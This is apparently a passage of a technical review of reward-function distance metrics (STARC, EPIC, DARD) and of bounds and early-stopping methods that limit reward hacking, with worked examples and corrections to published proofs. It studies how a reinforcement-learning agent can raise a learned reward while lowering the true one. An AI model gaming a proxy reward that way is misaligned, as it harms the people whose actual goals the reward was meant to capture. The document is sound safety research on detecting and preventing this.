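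In the three-action example, again leaving out the common factor 1/(1 − γ), the learned reward (1, 0, −1) and the true reward (1, 0.2, −1.2) are at an angle of 9°. Dividing each by its length gives (0.707, 0, −0.707) and (0.635, 0.127, −0.762). The largest difference between entries is 0.127, so the standardised loss is at most 0.254. Multiplying by the length of the true reward, 1.575, gives 0.40, and dividing by its range, 2.2, gives a normalised regret of at most 0.18. The worst move, from action 2 to an even mixture of actions 1 and 3, leaves the learned reward unchanged but lowers the true reward by 0.3, a normalised regret of 0.14.

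### Why a large distance allows one

All STARC metrics are also complete. For each environment and metric there is a positive constant k such that, for all L and T, some pair of policies with J_L(π₂) ≥ J_L(π₁) satisfies

J_T(π₁) − J_T(π₂) ≥ k · (max J_T − min J_T) · d(L, T)

(The definition adds that the distance must be zero when neither reward distinguishes between any policies.)

The reason is that value is a linear function on the occupancy polytope, so policies with equal value under the learned reward lie on a flat slice through it. If the true reward points in a slightly different direction, true value varies along the slice, and an agent can move along it and lose true reward without losing learned reward. The loss depends on the angle between the projected rewards and on how far the agent can move before it reaches the edge of the polytope.

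Skalse and colleagues guarantee some room to slide by placing a sphere inside the polytope. A sphere always fits because the polytope has full dimension in the space of directions in which policies can differ. If the sphere has diameter D and the projected true reward has length r, sliding across the sphere lowers the true reward by r · D · sin θ for angles up to 90°. At larger angles the true reward can fall even further, since the agent can move directly against it while still raising the learned reward.

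In the three-action example, the largest circle inside the triangle has diameter 0.816. The loss across it is 1.575 × 0.816 × sin 9°, or about 0.20, which is a normalised regret of 0.09. By the two arguments, the worst-case regret is between 0.09 and 0.18, and its actual value is 0.14.

In larger polytopes, the largest sphere that fits is smaller relative to the polytope. With one state and 100 actions, its diameter is only 1.4 percent of the polytope's, so this argument guarantees a much smaller loss at the same angle. The soundness proof has a similar weakness. It obtains its constants from the general fact that norms agree up to constant factors, which shows that U exists but doesn't give a useful value for it.

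### How unique the distance is

Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are two such distances. Completeness of d₁ means that k₁ · d₁ is at most the worst-case normalised regret, and soundness of d₂ means that this regret is at most U₂ · d₂. Together these give

d₁ ≤ (U₂ / k₁) · d₂

and the same argument works the other way round. So a reward ball under one distance always contains a smaller ball under the other and fits inside a larger one.

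Skalse and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics, and they call their result "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between rewards. That seems too strong to me in practice, because the constant factors may be enormous. If U₂/k₁ is 1,000, a radius of 0.001 under d₂ guarantees only a radius of 1 under d₁, which may exclude very little. The theorem does settle which rewards should count as equivalent, and it shows that all sound and complete distances go to zero on the same sequences of rewards.

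The theorem's regret bound covers every change of policy that does not lower the learned reward, including changes that no training run would make. Take the learned reward (1, 0, −1) and the true reward (1, 0.9, −1.9), which are 28° apart. Action 1 is best under both, so an agent that fully optimises the learned reward loses nothing. But moving from action 2 to an even mixture of actions 1 and 3 leaves the learned reward unchanged and lowers the true reward by 1.35 out of a range of 2.9, a normalised regret of 0.47. Someone who is sure that training will reach the optimum could therefore tolerate much larger distances. Skalse separately characterises the rewards that share their optimal policies, and this allows many more changes than shaping, scaling and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might permit more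 lenient distances. The strong definition seems right for reward hacking, since training often stops well before the optimum.

### The test on random environments

Skalse and colleagues presented two experiments at ICLR 2024. The larger one used randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Each action could lead to only about five of the states on average, so that the choice of action mattered.

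Most pairs of random rewards are nearly perpendicular, so testing only random pairs would have produced few small distances. The researchers therefore generated 16 pairs of rewards in each environment and moved from one reward in each pair to the other in 16 equal steps. They compared the starting reward with the reward at each step, which gave 49,152 comparisons across 192 environments. They also added random scaling, constants or shaping to some of the rewards.

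For every pair, the researchers found the best policy under each reward and measured how much that policy lost under the other reward, as a share of the range. They averaged the two losses and checked how well 223 distances correlated with the average. The distances combined several canonicalisations with several norms for the division and for the final measurement. Some norms weighted each transition by its probability. The table gives the correlations for five canonicalisations, and the last two columns cover only distances that include the division step.

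| Canonicalisation | L2 for both steps | L1 for both steps | Best choice of norms | Worst choice of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL (a STARC metric) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

With L2 norms, which EPIC and DARD originally used, the STARC metric did clearly better than either. With L1 norms it improved a little, but so did the others, and with the best norms for each, the gap between EPIC and VAL shrank to about 0.04. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance that isn't a STARC metric, because it removes shaping but not redistribution. It did well only with norms that weight transitions by their probability. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting has much the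 same effect as removing redistribution, since it ignores impossible transitions and discounts unlikely ones.

Nyanhongo and colleagues describe the improvement over EPIC and DARD as marginal. That is fair for the best versions of each, but VAL was also much less sensitive to the choice of norm. It beat EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations, though many of EPIC's worst results came from weighting transitions in one step and not in the other, which a careful user would probably avoid. VAL's correlation never fell below 0.707 when the rewards were divided by a norm. Without that division, no canonicalisation in the table exceeded 0.34.

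The metrics in the last row are all sound and complete, so they are equivalent up to constant factors, yet their correlations with regret range from 0.707 to 0.873. The constants evidently affect the correlation even in environments this small.

I would be cautious about using this test to support a reward ball. A ball requires knowing the largest regret that can occur at each distance, but a correlation describes the general trend. The experiment also measured regret only between optimal policies, while the theorems cover all pairs of policies. The random rewards may also have favoured STARC. Each reward had an independent random entry for every next state, so much of its variation was redistribution, which VAL removes but EPIC does not. Rewards written or learned for a real task may have less of it.

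### The Reacher test

The other experiment tested the metric in Reacher, a continuous environment where exact calculation is impossible. A simulated arm moves its fingertip towards a target. The state has 11 dimensions and the action has 2. The true reward is minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty for large actions.

Skalse and colleagues compared it with four other rewards, using VAL and the L2 norm. They trained a neural network on each reward to estimate V for a random policy, and estimated the norms from sampled transitions.

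| Reward compared with the true one | Distance in theory | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random potential shaping | 0 | 0.897 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | small | 1.257 |
| Random reward | about 1.41 | 1.378 |
| Exact opposite of the true reward | 2 | 1.706 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their sizes are very inaccurate. The shaped reward is equivalent to the true one, yet its estimated distance corresponds to an angle of 53°. Skalse and colleagues think this is probably because the estimate sums absolute values, so sampling errors add up instead of cancelling. This doesn't explain why the estimate for the opposite reward is too low. A simple explanation for both is that independent errors make any two rewards look less related than they are, which pushes all distances towards 1.41.

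Such errors could plausibly come from the value network. If its estimate of V(s) is wrong by e(s), the canonical reward contains an extra term, the average of γe(S′) − e(s) over next states S′. This term is potential shaping, so it doesn't change the order of policies, but it does add to the measured distance. EPIC avoids this problem because it doesn't need a value function.

The errors may not matter much for ranking several candidate rewards, but they are serious for a reward ball, because its radius is an absolute threshold. A developer who used this estimator with a radius of 0.5 would exclude a reward that is equivalent to the true one. Enlarging the radius to 0.9 to allow for the noise would also admit rewards that really are 53° away.

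The appendix to the STARC paper describes another Reacher reward, which matches the true one on possible transitions and is random on impossible ones. It would have tested the main advantage of STARC over EPIC, but the table of results does not include it.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that comparing rewards directly is meant to avoid training policies, but estimating a value function is itself an iterative process that can take about as much computation. The objection has some force, though VAL only has to evaluate one fixed policy, which is usually easier than searching for the best one. Researchers can choose that policy for convenience, and the agent never has to act on a reward that might be dangerous.

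No independent group seems to have repeated either experiment. The closest later evidence concerns EPIC and comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which examines methods that revise a reward function over several rounds. It measures the EPIC distance from each round's best reward to the benchmark's own. If closer rewards led to higher benchmark scores, the rank correlation between distance and score should be clearly negative. It was −0.08 on the ten robot-arm tasks of the MT10 benchmark and +0.08 on a set of MuJoCo simulations, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

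The comparison used 1,024 transitions from policies that were already competent, so it could easily have missed errors on transitions those policies rarely produce, as EPIC did with the Mirage reward. The benchmark score also reflects how easy a reward is to learn from. The result is therefore little evidence for or against STARC's theorems, but it is a reason not to assume that correlations found in small random environments will hold in larger tasks.

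### What has to stay fixed

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. STARC metrics can be computed in continuous environments such as Reacher, but the proofs don't extend to those environments, because two norms on an infinite-dimensional space may not be within constant factors of each other.

The discount factor also has to stay the same. Shaping with γ = 0.9 adds 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, this is harmless shaping plus a penalty of 0.09Φ(s′) on every transition. The agent loses a reward of 0.9 each time it enters a state with a potential of 10, and the order of policies can change.

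The most important condition is that the environment's dynamics stay fixed, because redistribution is defined by the transition function. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful limitation. VAL needs only samples from the environment, which reinforcement learning requires anyway, and a developer who plans to deploy the agent in a different environment can sample from that one instead.

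This answer works if the developer has access to the deployment environment. Suppose a learned reward swaps the values that the true reward in the button example gives the two rooms. While a coin decides the room, the two rewards order all policies identically and their STARC distance is zero. If a door replaces the coin, the projected angle rises to more than 179°. An agent trained on the learned reward would then walk into the second room every time and lose nearly the whole range of true reward. EPIC would have put the two rewards almost as far apart as possible even with the coin.

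The angle can also change in the opposite direction. The rewards that disagree only about which button to press are 180° apart with the coin and about 0.6° apart with the door.

EPIC can show that rewards differ in ways that might matter in some environment, while STARC measures how much the difference can matter in a particular one. Skalse and colleagues also describe versions of STARC that don't depend on the dynamics, but these have weaker guarantees, for the same reason that EPIC does. If a developer can list the environments in which the agent might operate, it seems better to compute a STARC distance in each. A reward ball would then need a bound for every environment on the list.

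## Turning a radius into a bound on reward hacking

Every STARC metric has some constant U that converts a distance into a bound on normalised regret, but the general proof doesn't give its size. In all but the very simplest environments, every ball around the learned reward, however small, contains a reward that ranks some pair of policies differently, so a developer can't avoid the need for U by choosing a smaller radius.

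### Why every ball allows some hacking

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues prove that if two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on a set of policies that contains an open set, then they rank all the policies in that set in the same order. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition, so the theorem applies to it.

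The proof uses the occupancy polytope, in which the occupancy measures of policies near any policy in the open set fill a small ball. Those with the same learned value as the centre form a flat slice through the ball, and those with the same true value form another. If the slices differ, they cut the ball into four wedges, and in one of them the learned value is higher than at the centre and the true value is lower. Moving from the centre into that wedge is reward hacking. If the slices coincide, the two values rise in either the same direction or opposite directions. Hacking is again possible if the directions are opposite. If they are the same, the two rewards rank policies identically across the whole polytope, because value is linear in the occupancy measure.

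The paper does not discuss reward balls, but its result implies that if the polytope has at least two dimensions, every ball of positive radius around a non-trivial learned reward contains a reward that forms a hackable pair with it. This is because tilting the learned reward by any angle, however small, produces a reward that is not equivalent to it. The exception is an environment with one state and two actions, where the polytope is a line segment. A non-trivial reward is then highest at one end or the other, so a ball with a radius below 180° contains only rewards that agree with the learned one.

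The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible under the learned reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Skalse and colleagues show that both of these sets contain open sets. With a finite set of policies, however, a reward can be unhackable with respect to the learned one without being equivalent to it. One can find such a reward by rotating the learned reward towards its opposite until two policies that it ranked differently first tie. If the agent in the three-action example can only use pure actions, this happens at 30°, where the reward (1, 1, 0) makes actions 1 and 2 equal.

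*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small mistake in the result on finite sets. The result fails if all the occupancy measures lie on one line, and the simplest such set has only two policies. Any non-trivial reward gives one of the two a higher return, so two such rewards rank the policies either the same way or in opposite ways.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that its repaired reward is unhackable on a set of two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. It first proves that the best policy is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. The result does not cover the policies that training passes through on the way to the best policy. A neural network that outputs action probabilities can change them by tiny amounts, so it moves through a continuum of policies.

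Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so unsafe to optimise. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment. The recommendation is sensible, but their theorem doesn't show that optimisation will do any harm. Karwowski and colleagues tested pairs of randomly generated rewards in grid worlds, trees and random environments, with 30,400 data points. By the theorem, nearly all of these pairs must be hackable, yet the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3 percent of cases.

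Skalse and colleagues also describe their definition as arguably too strict. They suggest counting a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than some ε in true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a similar idea for errors in a model of the environment. It calls two models ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, with a gap in value of more than ε under each model.

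For rewards between 0 and 1, its simplified bound on the size of such a disagreement is δ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and δ measures how far apart the two models' next-state probabilities can be, on a scale from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9, the bound is 1, while values can differ by at most 10. If the discount factor is 0.99, the bound is 100, which is the largest difference possible. A developer who computes a STARC distance in a learned model of the environment has to allow for this error as well as the radius.

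For reward hacking, however, requiring both differences to exceed ε seems wrong. Training can greatly reduce true reward even if the gain in learned reward is tiny. Normalised regret avoids this problem because it measures only the loss in true reward.

### Testing a single pair of policies

Karwowski and colleagues give an exact test for whether a ball contains a reward that reverses a particular pair. Suppose training moves from policy π_A to policy π_B. Some reward within a projected angle θ of the learned reward L prefers π_A to π_B exactly when

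[J_L(π_B) − J_L(π_A)] / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < ‖L‖ · sin θ

Here η_A and η_B are the occupancy measures of the two policies and ‖L‖ is the length of the learned reward after projection. The left side is the gain in learned reward per unit of distance travelled through the polytope.

To see why this works, let β be the angle between the move and the learned reward. Dividing the left side by ‖L‖ gives cos β. The least favourable reward in the ball is the learned reward tilted by θ directly away from the move, which puts it at an angle of β + θ to the move. The move lowers this reward if β + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos β < sin θ.

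Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for angles up to 180°, but it holds only up to 90°, because the sine decreases beyond that. At 180°, the formula implies that no reward in the ball falls when a policy change raises the learned reward, even though the ball then contains the learned reward's exact opposite. Above 90°, for any two policies with different occupancy measures, some reward in the ball ranks them in the opposite order from the learned reward. The mistake matters little in practice, since nobody would want to rely on so large a radius.

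In the three-action example, the learned reward has length √2, and moving from action 2 to action 1 raises it by 1 over a distance of √2. Dividing this increase by the reward's length and this distance gives 0.5, the sine of 30°, which is the angle at which the two actions tie.

Moves to mixtures are much easier to reverse. The earlier move from action 2 to a 55/45 mixture of actions 1 and 3 gains only 0.1 over a distance of 1.23, so any radius above 3.3° includes a reward function that reverses it. For a 51/49 mixture the threshold falls to 0.7°, and it approaches zero as the mixture becomes even.

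A developer can use the test without knowing the true reward to find the largest radius at which the trained policy is certain to be no worse than the reference policy. Karwowski and colleagues use the same inequality to decide when to stop training early. But the test shows only whether a loss is possible, not how large it could be.

### From an angle to a largest loss

The bounds and examples in the rest of this section are original derivations, except where a source is named. They start by scaling the learned reward L and the true reward T to a projected length of 1. If the angle between them is θ, then

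T = cos θ · L + sin θ · u

where u is a direction perpendicular to L, also of length 1. Now consider a move d = η₂ − η₁ that does not lower the learned reward. The change in true reward is

T · d = cos θ · (L · d) + sin θ · (u · d)

For angles up to 90°, the first term cannot be negative. In the second term, u · d is at least minus the length of the move. That length is at most the diameter D of the polytope (the greatest distance between any two occupancy measures), so the loss is at most D sin θ. Above 90°, the bound fails because cos θ is negative, so gains in learned reward can reduce the true reward.

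For a true reward of length 1, the gap between the best and worst policies, by which normalised regret divides the loss, is the width of the polytope in the direction of the reward. If w is the polytope's smallest width in any direction, then

normalised regret ≤ (D / w) · sin θ

So the constant depends on how elongated the polytope is. Karwowski and colleagues give 2/(1 − γ) as a crude upper bound on the diameter D. The 2 can be replaced with √2, because occupancy measures have no negative entries and the angle between two of them is therefore at most 90°. But a small diameter doesn't help if the width is even smaller.

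For the three-action triangle, the diameter is the side length √2 and the smallest width is the height √1.5, both up to a common factor of 1/(1 − γ). Their ratio is 2/√3, or about 1.15, so at 10° the bound on normalised regret is 20.1 percent.

The exact figure for this learned reward is a little lower. The worst move is from action 2 to an even mixture of actions 1 and 3. It is perpendicular to the learned reward and has length √1.5, so it lowers the true reward by √1.5 · sin θ. For angles up to 30°, actions 1 and 3 are still the best and the worst under the true reward, and their values differ by √2 · cos θ. The worst normalised regret is therefore

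(√3 / 2) · tan θ

This is 15.3 percent at 10° and 50 percent at 30°. Beyond 30° the formula changes, because action 2 becomes either the best action or the worst, depending on which way the reward tilts.

With more actions, the polytope becomes more elongated. Suppose there is one state and 100 actions. The diameter is still √2, but a reward of length 1 that divides the actions into two equal groups has a range of only 0.2, because its length is spread over 100 entries. The ratio of diameter to range is about 7.1, and the bound allows a total loss at 8.1°.

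A total loss is possible at that angle. Suppose the true reward is 1 for 50 of the 100 actions and −1 for the other 50, and the learned reward is the same except that it gives 0 to one good action and one bad one. The learned reward is correct for 98 of the 100 actions and is 8.1° from the true reward. Switching from that good action to that bad one leaves the learned reward unchanged but lowers the true reward from 1 to −1, which is its whole range.

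The diameter in the bound need only cover the policies that training can reach. For the true reward at 9° in the three-action example, the worst regret over all policies was 14 percent of the true reward's full range. If training can reach only policies whose learned reward is within 0.1 of the best, the diameter falls to a tenth of its former value, and the worst regret falls to 1.4 percent of that same range. The theorem on hackable pairs still applies to this smaller set, but hacking can do much less damage there.

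### A choice that seldom arises

Elongated polytopes also arise when some decisions are much rarer than others. Suppose a delivery robot chooses between a left and a right route in every episode. In 1 percent of episodes, a person steps in front of the robot, which then either stops or carries on. The two choices are independent, and rewards are undiscounted.

The true reward depends only on the response to the person, with 1 for stopping and −1 for carrying on. The learned reward assigns these same values, but also adds 0.0175 for the left route and −0.0175 for the right. The angle between the two rewards is 1°.

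Suppose the robot takes the right route and always stops for people. Switching to the left route raises the expected learned reward by about 0.035 per episode. If the robot also no longer stops for people, it loses 2 points of learned reward in 1 percent of episodes, an average of 0.02 per episode. Together, the changes raise the expected learned reward by about 0.015 but take the true reward from its highest possible value to its lowest, so normalised regret can be 100 percent at an angle of 1°.

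If the preference between the routes is ten times weaker, the angle is 0.1°. Switching routes now gains about 0.0035, which is enough to make up for carrying on in 17 percent of the encounters, so the worst normalised regret is about 17 percent. The polytope is a rectangle 100 times as long as it is wide, and the bound (D/w) · sin θ also gives 17 percent at 0.1°. Once the angle exceeds about 0.6°, the bound is above 100 percent and excludes nothing.

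A robot that fully optimises the learned reward in this example does no harm. It takes the left route and always stops, which is also the best behaviour under the true reward. Loss occurs only if training makes the two changes together and then goes no further. But this depends on the robot being able to choose its route and whether to stop independently. Suppose the left route is too narrow for the robot to stop. Going left now earns 0.0175 − 0.01 in learned reward per episode, while going right and always stopping earns 0.01 − 0.0175. The best policy under the learned reward is then the worst one under the true reward, even though the angle between the rewards is still about 1°.

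The example is extreme because the true reward ignores the routes completely. The smallest width allows for the least favourable true reward in the whole space, but a ball contains only rewards near the learned one. If the learned reward has a wide range, the ball may contain no reward with a very narrow range.

This gives a second bound. Let r be the range of the learned reward when its length is 1, and let φ be the angle whose cosine is r/D. The move from the worst to the best policy under the learned reward gains r, and its sideways component is at most √(D² − r²). Tilting the reward by θ changes the gain to at least r cos θ − √(D² − r²) · sin θ, which equals D cos(θ + φ). Every reward in the ball has at least this range, so

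normalised regret ≤ sin θ / cos(θ + φ)

as long as θ + φ is less than 90°. In the three-action example, r equals D, so φ is zero and the bound is tan θ. At 10° this is 17.6 percent, which is closer to the exact 15.3 percent than the earlier bound.

Suppose the robot's learned reward gives 0.1 and −0.1 for the routes instead of 0.0175 and −0.0175. With a radius of 1°, the bound based on the smallest width still excludes nothing. The new bound gives 19 percent, and the actual worst case is about 2 percent. When the learned reward differs substantially between options in a choice that arises often, and the angle is small, the true reward must also differ between them. A loss in the rare situation is then a small share of the true reward's range.

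Neither bound helps if both rewards depend mainly on rare events. A single rarely visited state can make the general constant very large. If the robot meets a person in one episode out of a million, the polytope is a million times as long as it is wide. Sampling may never find such a state, so an estimate of w from typical behaviour could be much too large, and the calculated bound would then be too small.

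### A metric whose constant is 1

The constant is large because an angle counts an error by its size in the reward vector, whereas the loss also depends on how often the agent can make the error matter. It is better to build this into the metric. The gap between the highest and lowest policy values, which Skalse and colleagues use as a norm in their soundness proof, can serve both for rescaling rewards and for measuring their difference. This gives a valid STARC metric:

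d(L, T) = range of (J_L / range of J_L − J_T / range of J_T)

Each range is the highest value minus the lowest over all policies. Dividing the values under each reward by their own range and subtracting one set from the other gives a difference for each policy, and d is the range of these differences.

Normalised regret never exceeds this distance. Write l and t for the rescaled learned and true values of a policy, and g for t − l. When training moves from π₁ to π₂, the normalised regret is

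t(π₁) − t(π₂) = [l(π₁) − l(π₂)] + [g(π₁) − g(π₂)]

The first bracket cannot be positive, because the move does not lower the learned reward. The second bracket is at most the range of g, which equals d(L, T). So the constant U is 1 in every finite environment.

The worst normalised regret, ρ, also bounds the distance d from above. After a shift, each reward's rescaled values run from 0 to 1. A policy with learned value 0 has a true value of at most ρ, since otherwise moving from it to the worst policy under the true reward would lose more than ρ. By the same reasoning, a policy with learned value 1 has a true value of at least 1 − ρ. A mixture of these two policies with learned value s then has a true value within ρ of s. Any other policy with learned value s has a true value within ρ of the mixture's, and so within 2ρ of s. The difference between true and learned values therefore lies between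 −2ρ and 2ρ, so d is at most 4ρ.

So the worst normalised regret is always between d/4 and d. The constants are therefore small, whereas those of STARC metrics in general may be enormous. A ball of radius 0.1 in this metric limits the loss to 10 percent. Any reward more than 0.4 away from the learned one allows a loss of over 10 percent for some pair of policies.

The table compares this distance with the projected angle and with the L2 distance after projection and scaling to length 1.

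| Pair of rewards | Projected angle | L2 distance | Range-based distance | Worst normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions | 10° | 0.17 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 100 actions, two of them wrong | 8.1° | 0.14 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Robot, weaker route preference | 0.1° | 0.002 | 0.30 | 17% |
| Robot, stronger route preference | 1° | 0.017 | 1.27 | 100% |

The robot's distance of 1.27 depends on how much of each reward's range comes from each choice. Routes account for about 64 percent of the learned reward's range and none of the true reward's range. The rescaled rewards therefore differ by about 0.64 on routes and by about 0.64 in the other direction on stopping. These differences add up because the choices are independent.

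The angle between the last pair of rewards is a tenth of the angle between the first pair, but the last pair allows a total loss instead of a loss of 15 percent. A radius therefore can't be interpreted without knowing its metric, and even an angle gives little information about the possible loss without the shape of the polytope. The angle also depends on how transitions are weighted. Weighting each transition by how often a random policy makes it, as a coverage distribution does, puts the robot's two rewards 9.9° apart instead of 1°.

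The drawback of the range-based distance is the amount of computation it requires. Calculating it for a known pair of rewards means solving six optimisation problems, to find the best and worst policies under each reward and under the difference between the rescaled rewards. Linear programming solves these exactly in a small finite environment, but in a large one each may require a training run. Training may also miss the policies for which the rescaled rewards differ most, which would tend to make the measured distance too small. If a developer cannot compute the ranges, they have to use an angle or an L2 distance and find some other way to limit how much the agent can gain from rare choices.

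## Choosing a policy that is safe for every reward in the ball

The bounds above cover every move that doesn't lower the learned reward, including moves that a developer could refuse to make. Karwowski and colleagues use this freedom to look for a policy that does well under every reward within a projected angle θ of the learned one. One of their methods stops ordinary training early, and the other changes the training objective.

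### Why true reward rises and then falls

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In reinforcement learning, it often appears as a true reward that rises and then falls while the learned reward keeps rising. Karwowski and colleagues explain this pattern by the shape of the occupancy polytope.

Suppose training starts from a policy inside the polytope and follows steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest. Until the policy reaches the boundary, it moves parallel to the projected learned reward. During this stage, the true reward also rises if it is less than 90° from the learned reward.

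Eventually training reaches a face of the polytope. It can't go through, so it moves along the face in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest. This direction can lower the true reward only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the learned reward and the line pointing straight out of the face.

In the three-action example, training from the uniform policy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) first moves probability from action 3 to action 1. Action 3 runs out of probability at (2/3, 1/3, 0), and training then moves probability from action 2 to action 1, along the edge of the triangle. The outward direction perpendicular to that edge is 30° from the learned reward, on the side that favours action 2.

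A true reward 45° from the learned one on the same side, with the same length of √2, is roughly (0.30, 0.82, −1.12). Its value rises from 0 at the uniform policy to 0.47 at the corner in the path, then falls to 0.30 at action 1, a drop of about 9 percent of the reward's range. If the true reward is instead 45° away on the other side, at (1.12, −0.82, −0.30), its value rises along the whole path.

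In larger polytopes, training may reach many faces. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain in learned reward per unit of movement never increases along a path of steepest ascent. If one segment were steeper than the one before it, a straight line from the start of the earlier segment to the end of the later one would have been steeper than the earlier segment, and training could have taken that line because the polytope is convex. The path therefore turns further and further from the learned reward, and a fall in true reward becomes more likely the longer training continues.

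### The stopping rule

The earlier test for whether a ball contains a reward that reverses a pair of policies also works for a single training step. Karwowski and colleagues stop before the first step for which

[J_L(πᵢ₊₁) − J_L(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < ‖L‖ · sin θ

No step taken before the algorithm stops lowers the policy's expected return under any reward function in the ball. So if the true reward is in the ball, the final policy is at least as good as the starting one.

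In the example, the learned reward increases by √2 per unit of movement along the first segment and by about 0.71 along the edge. With a radius of 20°, the threshold is 0.48, so training continues to action 1. With a radius of 45°, the threshold is 1, so training stops at (2/3, 1/3, 0). The table gives each policy's value under the learned reward and the two rewards at the ends of the 45° ball.

| Policy | Learned reward | True reward tilted towards action 2 | True reward tilted away from action 2 |
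|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Action 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.12 |

Stopping raises the worst-case value from 0.30 to 0.47 but lowers the learned reward by one third of a point, or one sixth of its range. The loss in true reward can be larger: if the true reward tilts away from action 2, stopping forgoes 0.64, a third of its range. Only rewards tilted more than 30° towards action 2 decrease along the edge, and they make up a sixth of the ball. For the other five sixths, stopping gives up any gain from continuing along the edge.

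Karwowski and colleagues also claim that the rule finds the policy with the highest worst-case value on the training path, provided the path satisfies a concavity condition. Under this condition, the gain in learned reward per unit of movement decreases along the path, so once a step fails the test, every later step fails too. Steepest ascent meets the condition, and they expect most training algorithms to come close. If an algorithm doesn't meet it, the rule may stop too soon, but the steps it has allowed are still safe.

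They state this result without a separate proof, and it needs a qualification. Potential shaping adds a constant to every policy's value, so "worst-case value" is undefined until we fix a zero point for each reward. The table uses the uniform policy as zero, which is also where training started. The result can fail if training starts elsewhere and the uniform policy is still the zero point. For example, with a radius of 45°, training that starts from (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) moves to (0.2, 0.8, 0) and stops. The worst-case value there is −0.43, while action 1, further along the path, has a worst-case value of 0.30.

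Measured relative to the starting policy, stopping has a worst case of 0.14 and action 1 has a worst case of −0.27, so stopping is the right choice. The rule protects a developer from ending up with a worse policy than they started with, but it isn't a way to find a policy that would be good whatever the starting point.

Implementations of the rule should use the inequality above rather than the pseudocode. The version Karwowski and colleagues published at ICLR 2024 still reverses the inequality, so training continues only while the gain is below the threshold. In the example, this would stop training before the first step at any radius under 90°.

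The pseudocode also uses the length of the raw reward instead of the projected reward. Adding 10 to all three rewards doesn't affect the choice between policies, but it increases the raw length from 1.4 to 17.4. A radius of 20° would then block the first step even if the inequality were corrected.

### Optimising the worst case directly

Karwowski and colleagues' second method looks at all policies instead of only those on one path. For any policy, the least favourable reward in the ball tilts directly away from the part of the occupancy measure that is perpendicular to the learned reward. If η⊥ is that part, the policy's worst-case value is

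cos θ · J_L(π) − sin θ · ‖L‖ · ‖η⊥‖

Dividing by cos θ gives the objective to maximise, for angles below 90°:

J_L(π) − tan θ · ‖L‖ · ‖η⊥‖

The worst-case objective rewards a policy for earning learned reward and penalises it for moving its occupancy measure perpendicular to the learned reward, with a penalty that grows with the radius. Because this objective is a minimum of linear functions, any local maximum on the polytope of occupancy measures is also global, which makes it practical to optimise.

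The occupancy measure needs the same projection as the reward before η⊥ is computed. In the three-action case, this means subtracting 1/3 from each probability. The paper's formula uses the unprojected occupancy measure and, taken literally, would rank action 1 above (2/3, 1/3, 0) at a radius of 45°. With the projection, the optimal policy is (2/3, 1/3, 0) for any radius above 30° and action 1 for any radius below 30°.

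A developer who wants to protect an existing policy can subtract its occupancy measure first. If the existing policy is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the best policy at 45° becomes (0.2, 0.8, 0), which the stopping rule also gives.

Both methods need occupancy measures. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating them from recorded behaviour, which is resource-intensive and noisy. Their other suggestion is to solve a system of linear equations, which they think could be approximated in large environments. They report no experiments with the worst-case objective.

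### What stopping early cost

Their experiments with the stopping rule use the same 30,400 data points, of which 19.3 percent showed true reward rising and then falling. For each environment, they drew a true reward at random and made ten learned rewards by moving in steps from it towards a second random reward. They then optimised each learned reward with increasing pressure, from nearly random behaviour to the best possible policy for that learned reward, and recorded the true reward along the way.

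Exact steepest ascent required too much computation, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Karwowski and colleagues therefore approximated it with two standard ways of controlling optimisation pressure. With the stopping rule, true reward did not fall in any run.

The rule lost a lot of true reward compared with training to the end. The table shows the losses for one of the two methods, and the losses for the other were similar.

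| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grid, rewards differ by square | 29% | 21% |
| Grid with a zero-penalty path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

In the random environments, half of the runs lost almost nothing. On the cliff grids, where a slip near the edge can bring a large penalty, a typical run lost nearly half. Individual runs ranged from losing everything to gaining 62 percent.

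In about four fifths of runs, true reward was highest at the end of training, so stopping early could only lose reward. Even in runs where true reward would have fallen, stopping early often lost more reward than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those runs. On that line, the gains and losses from early stopping balance when the fall would have been about 21 percent of the true reward's range, but the line accounts for only 23 percent of the variation. They recommend early stopping for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

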